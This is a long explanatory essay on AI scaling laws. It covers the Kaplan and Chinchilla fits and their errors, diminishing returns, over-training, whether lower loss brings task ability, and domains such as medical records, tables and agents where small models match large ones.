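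Lilian Weng's June 2026 review, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, discusses a closely related explanation, that the two teams counted parameters differently. According to Wallstreetcn, this is now the mainstream explanation. Kaplan's count omits the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up most of a very small model. This makes the smallest models look much smaller than they were, and so exaggerates how steeply the best size rises.

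Almeida is right that the 2020 recipe was wrong, and the warm-up is part of the learning-rate schedule he complains about. But Porian's corrections close the gap without changing the part of the schedule that Almeida considers decisive. "Bug" also suggests a mistake that a careful colleague would have caught, but each of these choices does little harm in a large model. They distorted the result because many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a commentary, argues that any team running the study under 2020 conditions would have obtained the same biased curve, which seems plausible.

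### What the formula gives for Gopher and Chinchilla

For their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a single formula to the final losses of all their runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, N^0.34 is about 7,800 and D^0.28 about 1,635, which gives

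L = 1.69 + 406.4/7,800 + 410.7/1,635 ≈ 1.99.

The table shows the same calculation for Chinchilla and for an imaginary model with infinitely many parameters trained on Gopher's text. The figures are rounded.

| Model | Unavoidable loss | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
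| Infinite model, Gopher's text | 1.690 | 0 | 0.251 | 1.941 |

Gopher's limited training text adds almost five times as much to its loss as its limited size does. Making the model larger with the same text could lower the loss by at most 0.052. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.031, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.088.

The formula isn't accurate enough to show that a model with 70 billion parameters beats an infinitely large one. Their predicted losses differ by only 0.004, and the published exponents are rounded to two decimals. If β were 0.284 instead of 0.28 and the other constants stayed the same, the infinite model would have the lower loss, at 1.916 compared with 1.919.

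The fit also contained a mistake. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu and colleagues, reconstructed the data and repeated the third method. Hoffmann's program had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped searching for the best constants too early. Hoffmann's team acknowledged the mistake. The faulty fit had disagreed with the other two methods about large models, recommending 20 trillion tokens for one with 280 billion parameters where they recommended 6 or 7 trillion. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* reports that the corrected fit agrees with them. The mistake undermines the constants in the calculation above, but correcting it strengthens the main conclusion, which all three methods now support.

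### How exact is the rule of 20 tokens per parameter?

Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and many developers adopted this ratio as a rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats it as a calibration based on real training runs, since it doesn't follow cleanly from the fitted constants. For example, the faulty third method recommended 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute, or about 60 tokens per parameter.

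The true optimum may be somewhat smaller or larger than these estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their line of best sizes bent slightly downwards at high compute, so the best large models may be even smaller than they estimated. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that can work the other way. The second method fits a parabola to each valley, which gives biased answers even for artificial data with no noise. Czech, Xu and colleagues applied their analysis to the published data for Meta's Llama 3 and concluded that the method recommends too few parameters. The error is small for a forecast of this kind. They estimated that it wastes the equivalent of 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million on a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

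Larger disagreements come from differences in how researchers run their experiments. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that their conclusions differ, including on the best ratio of text to parameters. The equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change the answer, and many papers leave out details needed to reproduce the work. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Chinchilla's main results hold even with fairly large, deliberate errors in the parameter counts. Constant or systematic errors, like those in Kaplan's study, affected the results most because they could make the best ratio change as models grew.

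The law also assumes that the kind of text stays the same and that the model sees each passage about once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) notes that Hoffmann's formula was calibrated for developers with plenty of text, which is becoming less realistic. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding that the best ratio is lower when the text is of higher quality. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* attributes much of the recent improvement in small models to text that is closer to what developers want the models to do. Mathematics, for example, is rare in ordinary web text, so a model has to learn a lot about forums and celebrities before it learns much mathematics. Its author admits that much of the essay is a practitioner's intuition. But it points out that clear scaling laws relate parameters and text of a fixed kind to loss on that text, and that people who speak of "scaling"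 anything else are usually relying on the authority of these laws.

### How much do the gains cost?

An exponent of 0.1 means that multiplying the resources by 1,024 (2¹⁰) halves the loss. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, put the usual exponents between 0.05 and 0.10 and call this regime unsustainable. At Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 for compute, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. Succi and colleagues compare this with ordinary numerical simulation, where a good method halves its error with about 1.4 times the resources and a method that needs four times as much is considered poor.

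Critics of their earlier work replied that these exponents are misleading because a language model's loss can't fall to zero. Kaplan's power laws ignore this floor, but Hoffmann's formula includes it and has exponents of about 0.3 for the loss above it. Halving that part of the loss then takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the text, or about 90 times the compute, which is still a lot but much less than a thousand or a million times.

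Succi and colleagues answer that the floor makes things worse. As a model approaches it, the total loss falls more and more slowly, so the effective exponent drops from about 0.3 back to 0.1 or less. This is correct arithmetic, and the Chinchilla figures illustrate it. Removing half of its avoidable loss would take the total from 1.94 to only about 1.81. But it isn't obvious that the total is the right thing to measure. Suppose a program predicts the tosses of a fair coin. Even a perfect one has a loss of 0.69, so nobody can halve the loss of a program that is at 0.70, although it has almost nothing left to learn. For Succi and colleagues, an error that doesn't vanish with unlimited resources is a sign of a badly posed method. In language it is to be expected, because people are partly unpredictable. Their case is stronger if it rests on the 90-fold cost of halving what a model could still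 learn. (What a given fall in loss means for a model's skills is a further question.)

They also offer an explanation, building on work by Sharma and Kaplan, of why the exponents are small. It treats the data as points on a surface with d independent directions, and the model has to fill in the values between the points it knows. Halving the distance between neighbouring points takes twice as many points if there is one direction, and 2^d times as many if there are d. If the pattern is smooth and the model approximates it with straight pieces, the squared error falls as the fourth power of the distance, which makes the exponent about 4/d. With d around 100, their figure for language models, the exponent would be 0.04. For rough patterns, such as those in turbulent fluids, it would be smaller still. If this is right, the exponent depends largely on the data, and building larger models won't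 do much to raise it. Hoffmann and colleagues were more hopeful, and wrote that researchers should look for training methods that raise the exponents.

The main reply to the claim that scaling is unsustainable is that resources have also grown exponentially. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes rapid progress in AI alongside a "dizzying increase" in the size of the leading systems. If the compute for the largest training runs quadruples every year, a thousandfold increase takes five years. If better methods also halve the compute needed for a given result each year, effective compute grows eightfold a year, and the same increase takes a little over three years. Under a power law, exponential growth in resources lowers the loss by a steady percentage each year, so progress can look smooth even though each step takes many times the resources of the last.

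This reply explains why small exponents haven't stopped progress so far, but it doesn't refute Succi and colleagues, who ask whether the growth can continue. Spending can't quadruple every year forever, and how long it can do so depends on money, electricity and the supply of text, so we can't predict it from the exponents alone. The exponents do imply that improvement will slow sharply if the growth stops and better methods don't take over, because the next halving of the avoidable loss would need another 90-fold increase.

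### Why developers train small models for longer

Chinchilla's law gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. A company that serves a model to millions of people also pays for every answer, and a smaller model makes each answer cheaper.

Suppose a developer can reach the same loss with either 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 35 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Training the larger model takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and training the smaller one takes 8.4 × 10²³, which is 43% more. But the smaller model uses 70 billion fewer operations for every token it processes or generates, so after 3.6 trillion tokens it has used less compute overall. It also needs half the memory. The smaller model is therefore the better choice for a company with a popular chatbot, though not for a laboratory that wants to run its model only a few times.

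Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than was efficient because of hardware limits. Since 2023 companies have done this deliberately and on a much larger scale. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, more than ninety times the Chinchilla ratio. The run took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Gopher's, for a model one thirty-fifth of the size. Researchers call this over-training, although the term does not mean that the model is faulty. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* that developers can still predict the loss of such models from smaller experiments, and so can plan for it.

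Adding text can improve a model only up to a point, because in Hoffmann's formula it reduces only the third term. The second term depends on the number of parameters, so each size of model has a minimum loss that more text cannot lower. As a small model approaches that minimum, each further gain takes far more text than the last, and at some point a larger model becomes the only way to improve.

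## Does a lower loss make a model more capable?

A scaling law predicts how far a model's loss will fall, but people use models to write programs, add up figures or answer questions. We have good reason to expect lower loss to go with better performance on these tasks, because a model that has learned to add will predict what follows "17 + 25 =" better than one that hasn't. But sums make up a tiny part of the training text, so the average loss can fall a lot without the model getting better at addition.

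The way tests award marks widens the gap, because a model can improve a lot on a question without gaining a mark. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and one of the wrong answers 35%. If further training raises the right answer to 30% and leaves that wrong answer at 35%, the loss on the question falls from 2.30 to 1.20, but the model still picks the wrong answer and gets no mark. If the right answer later goes from 34% to 36%, the loss falls by only 0.06, but the model now gets full marks.

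### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. On some tasks, models below a certain size did about as well as chance, and larger ones suddenly did much better. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these jumps may come from the choice of metric.

Suppose a test gives credit only for a perfect ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. At 50% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% that rises to 11%, at 90% to 35%, and at 99% to 90%. So if accuracy per digit improves steadily, a plot of whole answers can stay almost flat and then jump.

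The dispute isn't settled. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) notes that a different metric can smooth some of the jumps but that others persist. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) attributes another explanation to Du and colleagues: some abilities start to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold. A developer can't tell from a flat stretch on a graph whether the ability will come later or never.

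### How often do scores follow the loss?

Gadre and colleagues found that the average error over many tasks followed the loss closely. Lourie and colleagues examined the same 46 tasks individually. Scores on only 18, or 39%, followed a smooth curve that a developer could have extrapolated. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then jumped.

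The 39% includes only tasks on which models improve *predictably*. Models also improve with scale on tasks where progress is noisy or comes in a sudden jump.

Some of the irregularity may also come from the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second research group. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one set of results and followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had more answer options. In the second group's results, the models' losses were too close together to show a trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Lourie and colleagues conclude that everyone has to check for a scaling law in their own setting. They acknowledge that better techniques may make task scores more predictable.

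A harder problem is that the loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, a set of questions about conversations and passages, to test models trained on one of two large text collections, C4 or RedPajama. At a given loss, the RedPajama models seemed to do better on CoQA when the loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models seemed to do better when it was measured on program code.

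In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) investigated what determines the relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the right answers to test questions. They plotted one against the other for over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Changing the model's size, the length of the passages it processes or the optimiser left the points on nearly the same curve, as did replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a quite different design. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially.

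This suggests that extra parameters help with tasks only by lowering the loss, so a small model that reaches the same loss as a large one on the same text should be about as good at the tasks. It also means that a model with a higher loss can be more useful than one with a lower loss if its developer chose better training text.

However, this finding only partly connects loss to capability, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the models' loss on the right answers, not how many questions they answered correctly. One series of Mamba models closely followed the curve on a school science test but never scored above chance.

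Lourie has since taken up this idea with a partly different team. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write that loss fully captures capability as long as the training data stay the same. They rely mostly on Mayilvahanan's result, but they also ran a few easy tests on small models of two designs, and all the results followed the same trend.

That claim is compatible with the 39% figure, because two models with the same loss can have the same score even if no one can predict what score a lower loss will bring. All models may follow the same curve of score against loss, which stays flat for a long stretch and then jumps.

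The 2026 study also suggests why results from small models are often irregular. Small models are very sensitive to settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see even the ordinary scaling law for loss, but with 256 combinations they got an accurate one. Few researchers search that widely, and any error in the loss carries over into forecasts of task scores.

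### Did knowledge tasks stay flat?

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) describes a case in which a lower loss seems to have brought no improvement in one skill. It covers two older families of open models: OPT, with seven models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and Pythia, with five from 70 million to 6.9 billion. Accuracy on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU stayed at 19% to 20% at every size, although the loss fell by 31%, from 3.1 to 2.1. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31% as the models grew, while accuracy on a test of recognising paraphrases stayed around 60%. Marín concludes that users of these two families gain little on knowledge-intensive tasks from models larger than one or two billion parameters.

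MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would score about 25%. Marín takes the lower score as a sign of systematic bias towards wrong answers, but the models may just have picked the same letter every time. Their score would then be the share of questions with that letter as the answer, and it would not change with model size.

The fall in loss may not reflect any improvement in mathematics either. Marín measured loss on the right answers. If these were single letters, a model that guessed by giving each of the four letters equal probability would have a loss of 1.39, which is better than the study's best loss of 2.1. The larger models may only have been learning that the reply should be a letter.

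In a second experiment, two of the OPT models start at 50% and 44% on MMLU questions, which is hard to reconcile with a flat score of 20%.

Marín ran the tests in January 2024 and does not claim that the result holds for other designs or for modern systems. It evidently doesn't hold for exam questions in general, since Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the whole MMLU correctly. The study is a useful warning that the loss on a set of questions can fall while the score does not change, but it is weak evidence for a ceiling, because models that are still too poor to begin a task would also show no change in score.

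### Predicting scores from compute

The best evidence for a reliable link comes from experiments that keep the recipe fixed. Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. For models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted a simple law directly to the scores:

−ln Q = A / C^α

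Q is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for guessing, and C is the training compute. A and α differ between benchmarks.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, and that the first model's score, Q, is 2%. The next five models will score about 14%, 38%, 61%, 78% and 88%. The law is smooth, but the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A researcher who had only the first and third models could easily think that an ability had emerged.

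Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs that used less compute, then used it to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The forecasts missed by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Forecasting the score directly from compute worked better than forecasting the loss and then using it to forecast the score, because the two-step method adds up the errors of both steps.

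Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI forecast the model's average result on a coding test from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. On individual problems, though, larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones.

These results are compatible with the 39%. A benchmark score combines results on many questions, which hides the erratic ones, and the twelve benchmarks in the Apple study are widely used tests on which models are known to improve. The fit also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. So the law can be used to forecast how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but it is little help in predicting when it will appear.

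A developer choosing a budget has a harder prediction to make, because finished models differ in their data and in their post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour and skills. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open models by many developers to estimate what score was attainable at each level of pre-training compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the models. The curve has no single exponent, because its slope changes. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves put the attainable score at 83% for following instructions, 54% for the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH, and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

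They then fitted curves to older models' scores and checked them against newer models. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the mathematics test, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so the same amount of compute was producing more skill than before.

This check is lenient, because a curve far above every model still covers only 100% of them, which counts as an error of two points. That may be why a flat line that ignored compute did nearly as well as the S-shaped curve, with an average error of 3.6 points against 2.2. The check does show that, on those four benchmarks, few newer models did better than their compute had seemed to allow.

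Zhang and colleagues also compared these finished models with ones that had only been through pre-training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU that depends heavily on knowledge, pre-training alone brought models close to the attainable score. On mathematics and following instructions, the models with only pre-training scored well below what was attainable. Post-training evidently adds much of the skill in those areas, which a law about pre-training loss can't predict. The larger models also kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, which is nearly the opposite of what Marín found for knowledge tasks.

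Three underlying factors account for about 95% of the variation in scores across the six benchmarks, and only the strongest clearly rises with compute. This gives some support to the idea that "capability" is a single thing, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubted, but six tests are a narrow basis for a claim about general ability.

### Small gains and long tasks

A score near its maximum can hide progress, as the discussion of ceiling effects showed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this hidden progress may be the most valuable kind, because many useful tasks require many steps in sequence.

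Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then *p* multiplied by itself H times. To find the length of task that the model completes half the time, set *p*^H equal to 0.5 and solve for H:

H = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Success at each step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
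| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% adds about four steps to the length of task it can complete. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600, although this would barely change its score on a test of single steps. At high accuracy, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues used a deliberately simple task to test how models behave. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with numbers. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning.

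All but the smallest models, which had 4 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn, and larger models stayed accurate for longer. That is a real benefit of size, since the task required no outside knowledge or planning. But even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, got through fifteen turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for its success rate to fall below half.

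The models became less accurate as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters could handle the length of the conversation but still did worse after seeing their own mistakes. One error makes the next more likely, so the steps aren't independent and the formula overestimates how well models do on long tasks.

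Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Also, unlike in the experiment, some steps in real work are harder than others, and a programmer who notices a mistake can usually undo it. The chance to undo mistakes would make the formula too pessimistic.

For reasoning models, then, a constant error rate may be a fair approximation. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made all five by distillation, training smaller models on the outputs of its large model R1. The tasks were to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets matched, find an item in a list, and say whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers gave each model 100 problems of each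 length, up to 500 items.

The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew, as a constant error rate would produce. From the speed of this decline, Laber and colleagues defined a typical length that each model could handle. This length rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.85, so doubling the parameters made it about 1.6 times as long. The other three tasks also gave exponents between 0 and 1.

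Laber and colleagues call this growth sublinear and see it as a possible limit of "naive scaling". The larger models didn't need fewer tokens to reach a correct answer either, so on the same list the largest model uses about 47 times as much compute as the smallest.

However, whether these returns are poor depends on the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and here the same doubling lets a model handle lists that are 61% longer. If we treat each number in the list as one step, the smallest model gets about 3.7% of steps wrong and the largest about 0.3%. The largest model would score only three or four percentage points higher on a test of single steps, yet it can handle a list 14 times as long as the smallest model can.

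Sinha and colleagues are right that small gains in accuracy can be worth a lot, but at an exponent of 0.69, each further halving of the error rate takes about 2.7 times as many parameters. That figure comes from one family of models with a single teacher. The largest model was built on Meta's Llama and the others on Alibaba's Qwen, so it differs from them in more than size.

### Better for whom?

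Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, dispute an assumption that all of these studies make, that a higher score means a better model. They distinguish the quality people care about, which nobody can observe directly, from the metric that stands in for it. For example, a program that suggests the next word may score well on accuracy, but a scientist writing a paper and a teenager texting a friend want different things from it.

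The argument in "Scaling Laws Do Not Scale" is mainly about the size of datasets, not the number of parameters. As a developer gathers data from more people, it will include more communities, which may disagree about what a good answer is. For example, researchers in India have found that fairness there involves caste and religion, which measures based on American anti-discrimination law can miss. A single metric has to favour somebody's standard, and rising scores may reflect improvement only by that standard. People whose language or way of life hardly appears on the web may not be in the data at all.

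Diaz and Madaio offer no experiment in which a larger model became worse for some community, and their argument doesn't imply that this would happen. A model could improve by every community's standards, but faster by some than by others. But they are right that a scaling law can't settle whether larger models improve for every community, since it describes whatever researchers chose to measure.

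Diaz and Madaio's opening example even gives some support to larger models. When developers train one model on many languages, it can perform worse in each, and performance tends to drop most in the less common languages. They attribute this to the languages competing for a limited number of parameters. If they are right, a speaker of a less common language may gain more from a larger model than an English speaker would, provided the developer has collected enough text in that language to train it.

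## On which tasks do small models match or beat large ones?

Much of the AI in daily use does a narrow job, such as estimating a hospital patient's risk of dying. Varoquaux and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the most common machine-learning models are linear models and decision trees, which are tiny compared with any language model. They also cite studies from medicine, education and robotics in which modest models matched or beat more elaborate ones. Some of these studies support the case against size much better than others, and some never tested a large model.

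### Medical records

The medical studies mostly compare three methods. Logistic regression multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Boosted decision trees, built by programs like XGBoost and LightGBM, sort patients using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether blood pressure is below 65. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Neural networks pass the facts through layers of artificial neurons and can find combinations of facts that nobody specified.

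*Predicting seizure outcome after epilepsy surgery* (Eriksson, Ripart and colleagues, 2023) compared how well logistic regression, a neural network and XGBoost predicted which children would be free of seizures a year after an operation. The study used the records of 797 children at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Logistic regression was right for 72% of the children and the other two were each right for 71%, a difference well within the margin of error.

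The neural network had only two hidden layers, with 5 and 10 neurons. If each child's record contained 30 numbers, the network would have 226 parameters. Eriksson and colleagues deliberately kept it small so that it would not just memorise the patients. A more flexible method didn't help in this study, but a large model might have.

None of the three models predicted outcomes very well. Of the children whose outcome was known, 67% were free of seizures, so predicting success for every child would have been right just as often. More patients would probably not have helped much. When Eriksson and colleagues trained the models on groups of 20 to 700 children, improvement levelled off at around 400, and extending the curve to 2,000 showed little further gain. Selecting the most informative facts did help, while adding uninformative ones made the predictions worse. The records may not contain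 much more information about how an operation will turn out, in which case no model of any size could predict much better from them.

The evidence from general hospital records is more complicated. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on 216,221 stays in two American hospital systems. The networks could use everything in a patient's record, including the doctors' notes. A day after admission, they had a 95% chance in one system and a 93% chance in the other of assigning a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, compared with 85% and 86% for a logistic regression. Guessing would score 50%. Doctors who relied on the networks would have had to check seven or eight patients to find one who was going to die, compared with about 15 using the regression.

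The logistic regression used only 28 facts about each patient, which weakens the larger model's apparent win. Varoquaux and colleagues say the study's appendices show logistic regression doing as well as the networks. *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (2024) also cites the study as a case where the simple method does about as well. If they are right, the networks' lead in the main results came mostly from having more information about each patient. That would count against elaborate models but in favour of large amounts of data, which is also a form of scale.

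*HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) is a more thorough comparison, based on more than 33,000 admissions to intensive care in Bern. It tests boosted trees against four kinds of neural network, including a Transformer, on six tasks. The table gives results for the better of two versions of the trees and the best of the networks. Average precision is higher when fewer of a model's alarms are false.

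| Task | Measure | Boosted trees | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Chance of ranking two patients correctly | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Death in intensive care | Average precision | 62.6% | 61.0% |
| Type of illness | Accuracy, averaged over types | 45.8% | 42.7% |
| Circulatory failure | Average precision | 38.9% | 36.8% |
| Respiratory failure | Average precision | 60.4% | 59.4% |
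| Urine output | Error, ml/kg per hour | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Remaining stay | Error, hours | 57 | 59.5 |

The trees lead on all but one of these measures, though often narrowly. On the last four tasks, which required repeated predictions throughout the patient's stay, the basic version of the trees used only the latest measurements, while the networks had the patient's whole history. However, logistic regression, the simplest method, did badly on some tasks. Its average precision on circulatory failure was only 30.5%, worse than every neural network's.

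The networks did worse partly because the records were long. A week of measurements at five-minute intervals makes 2,016 steps. As Yèche and colleagues shortened the history, the Transformer's predictions of respiratory failure at first improved and almost matched those of the trees. So the gap was partly due to the networks' design, and other designs might do better.

Neural networks do outperform simpler models on some tasks. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Architectures for Predicting Readmission to the ICU*, the best network, which processed each patient's diagnoses and treatments in sequence, had an average precision of 33.1%, compared with 25.7% for logistic regression. Some other changes that increased the networks' capacity helped only occasionally, which suggests that handling the order of events mattered more than size.

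Simple methods do well on medical records partly because there aren't many patients. *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* notes that a hospital database typically covers a few hundred thousand people. Suppose only four patients in the training data took a rare drug, and three of them died. A flexible model may treat the drug as deadly, or as deadly for women over 60 admitted on a Tuesday. A simpler model has fewer ways to make this kind of mistake.

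### Business tables

Varoquaux had already studied a similar question about tables of data, where each row might be a customer and each column a fact about them. In 2022 he, Grinsztajn and Oyallon compared boosted trees with neural networks on 45 datasets and found that trees did better on tables of around 10,000 rows. They suggested that useless columns harm neural networks' accuracy more, and that the networks have trouble fitting abrupt changes. If an insurer's claims fall sharply once drivers reach 25, a tree can capture this with a single test of age, but a neural network tends to fit a smooth curve through the drop.

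Two later systems have weakened this example. One is TabPFN, a neural network that Hollmann and colleagues described in Nature in January 2025. It was pre-trained on millions of artificial tables to predict the missing entries of a column from the rest of the table, and it can do the same for a real table with no further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat boosted trees, and it took seconds where tuning the trees took hours.

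The second system, TabICL, came out a few weeks later and can handle tables with up to 500,000 rows. Varoquaux himself co-wrote the paper on it. TabICL did about as well as TabPFN across 200 datasets, and on the 53 with more than 10,000 rows it beat both TabPFN and CatBoost, a leading program for boosted trees. By the time the critique appeared at a conference in 2025, its claim that trees predict better on tables no longer held for many tables.

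This is weak evidence for large models, because both networks are far smaller than even a small language model. They overtook the trees because they had already learned from a huge number of other tables, whereas earlier networks started from scratch on each new one. A fairly small model could hold what it learned from all those tables.

### Students and household robots

Teaching software often has to estimate what a student knows from her answers so far. Varoquaux and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Ding and Larson turned each sequence of answers into a list of numbers using a random procedure they never trained. Predictions based on these numbers were better than those of fully trained neural networks and older statistical models. This is good evidence that the training added little, but weaker evidence about size, because a random network can have as many parameters as a trained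 one.

The critique's robotics example is a 2024 system by Fu and colleagues that can serve dishes and do other household jobs after people have shown it how. It processes images with ResNet18, a 2016 image-recognition network that has 11 million parameters and takes up 22 megabytes. This shows that a useful robot can be built around a small network. But the critique doesn't mention any comparison with a larger network, so we can't tell whether one would have made fewer mistakes or worked better in an unfamiliar kitchen.

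### Narrow jobs for language models

Small language models can also compete with larger ones on narrow tasks. *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing* (Arana-Catania and Jefferies, 2026) tested five models on writing catalogue records for 87 dissertations at Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, most of them from the 16th and 17th centuries. The models received scanned pages and had to return a complete record in one of three formats. Each model worked from 12 versions of the instructions, which gave 5,220 records in total.

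Arana-Catania and Jefferies scored the records on three measures of similarity to the library's old catalogue cards. GPT-4.1-mini came first on six of the nine combinations of format and measure, and GPT-5 on the other three. The researchers conclude that larger and newer models are not necessarily better. But they also compared some of the records with 13 that experts had recently made from scratch, and the models ranked differently in that comparison. For the format that libraries use most, the table shows how closely the wording of the models' records matched that of the reference records, on a scale from 0 to 1.

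| Model | Match with catalogue cards | Match with expert records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.746 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 | 0.681 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.664 | 0.080 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.592 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.530 | 0.138 |

GPT-4.1 goes from last place to first, possibly because the cards are brief, so a model that writes a fuller record loses marks for its additions whether they are right or wrong. Some of GPT-4.1's additions were wrong. For example, it gave one dissertation a height of 22 cm, although the scans showed no scale.

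The comparison with the experts is more relevant to a library that wants good modern records, but it covers only 13 dissertations. OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed the sizes of these models either, so only the names suggest which are larger. The test does show that a cheap model can do about as well as an expensive one at copying basic facts from a title page.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2024) got a similarly mixed result in *Can LLMs plan paths in the real world?*, when they asked three models for driving directions. On a city route, Mistral 7B, with 7.3 billion parameters, made four major errors, while GPT-4 made eight. On a suburban route, Mistral made eleven and GPT-4 five, and Mistral's directions left gaps of 83 miles on a 30-mile trip. None of the models reached the destination on the country route. These models are old now, and a handful of routes is too few to rank them. Chen and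 colleagues used Waze, an ordinary navigation app, to find the correct routes, which suggests that the best tool for a narrow job may not be a language model.

### Small models inside agents

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files and running other software. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, argued that small models should handle most of these steps. Many of the steps are repetitive, such as turning a request into a database query in a fixed format. A model that runs on a consumer's computer can learn to do this reliably, and the agent can send the occasional hard step to a large model.

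The argument is plausible, and acting on it would save a lot of money, but NVIDIA's researchers supported it mainly with estimates. Agents' tasks also have many steps, so even a low error rate can make a mistake likely. A small model that gets 95% of steps right completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that gets 99.5% right.

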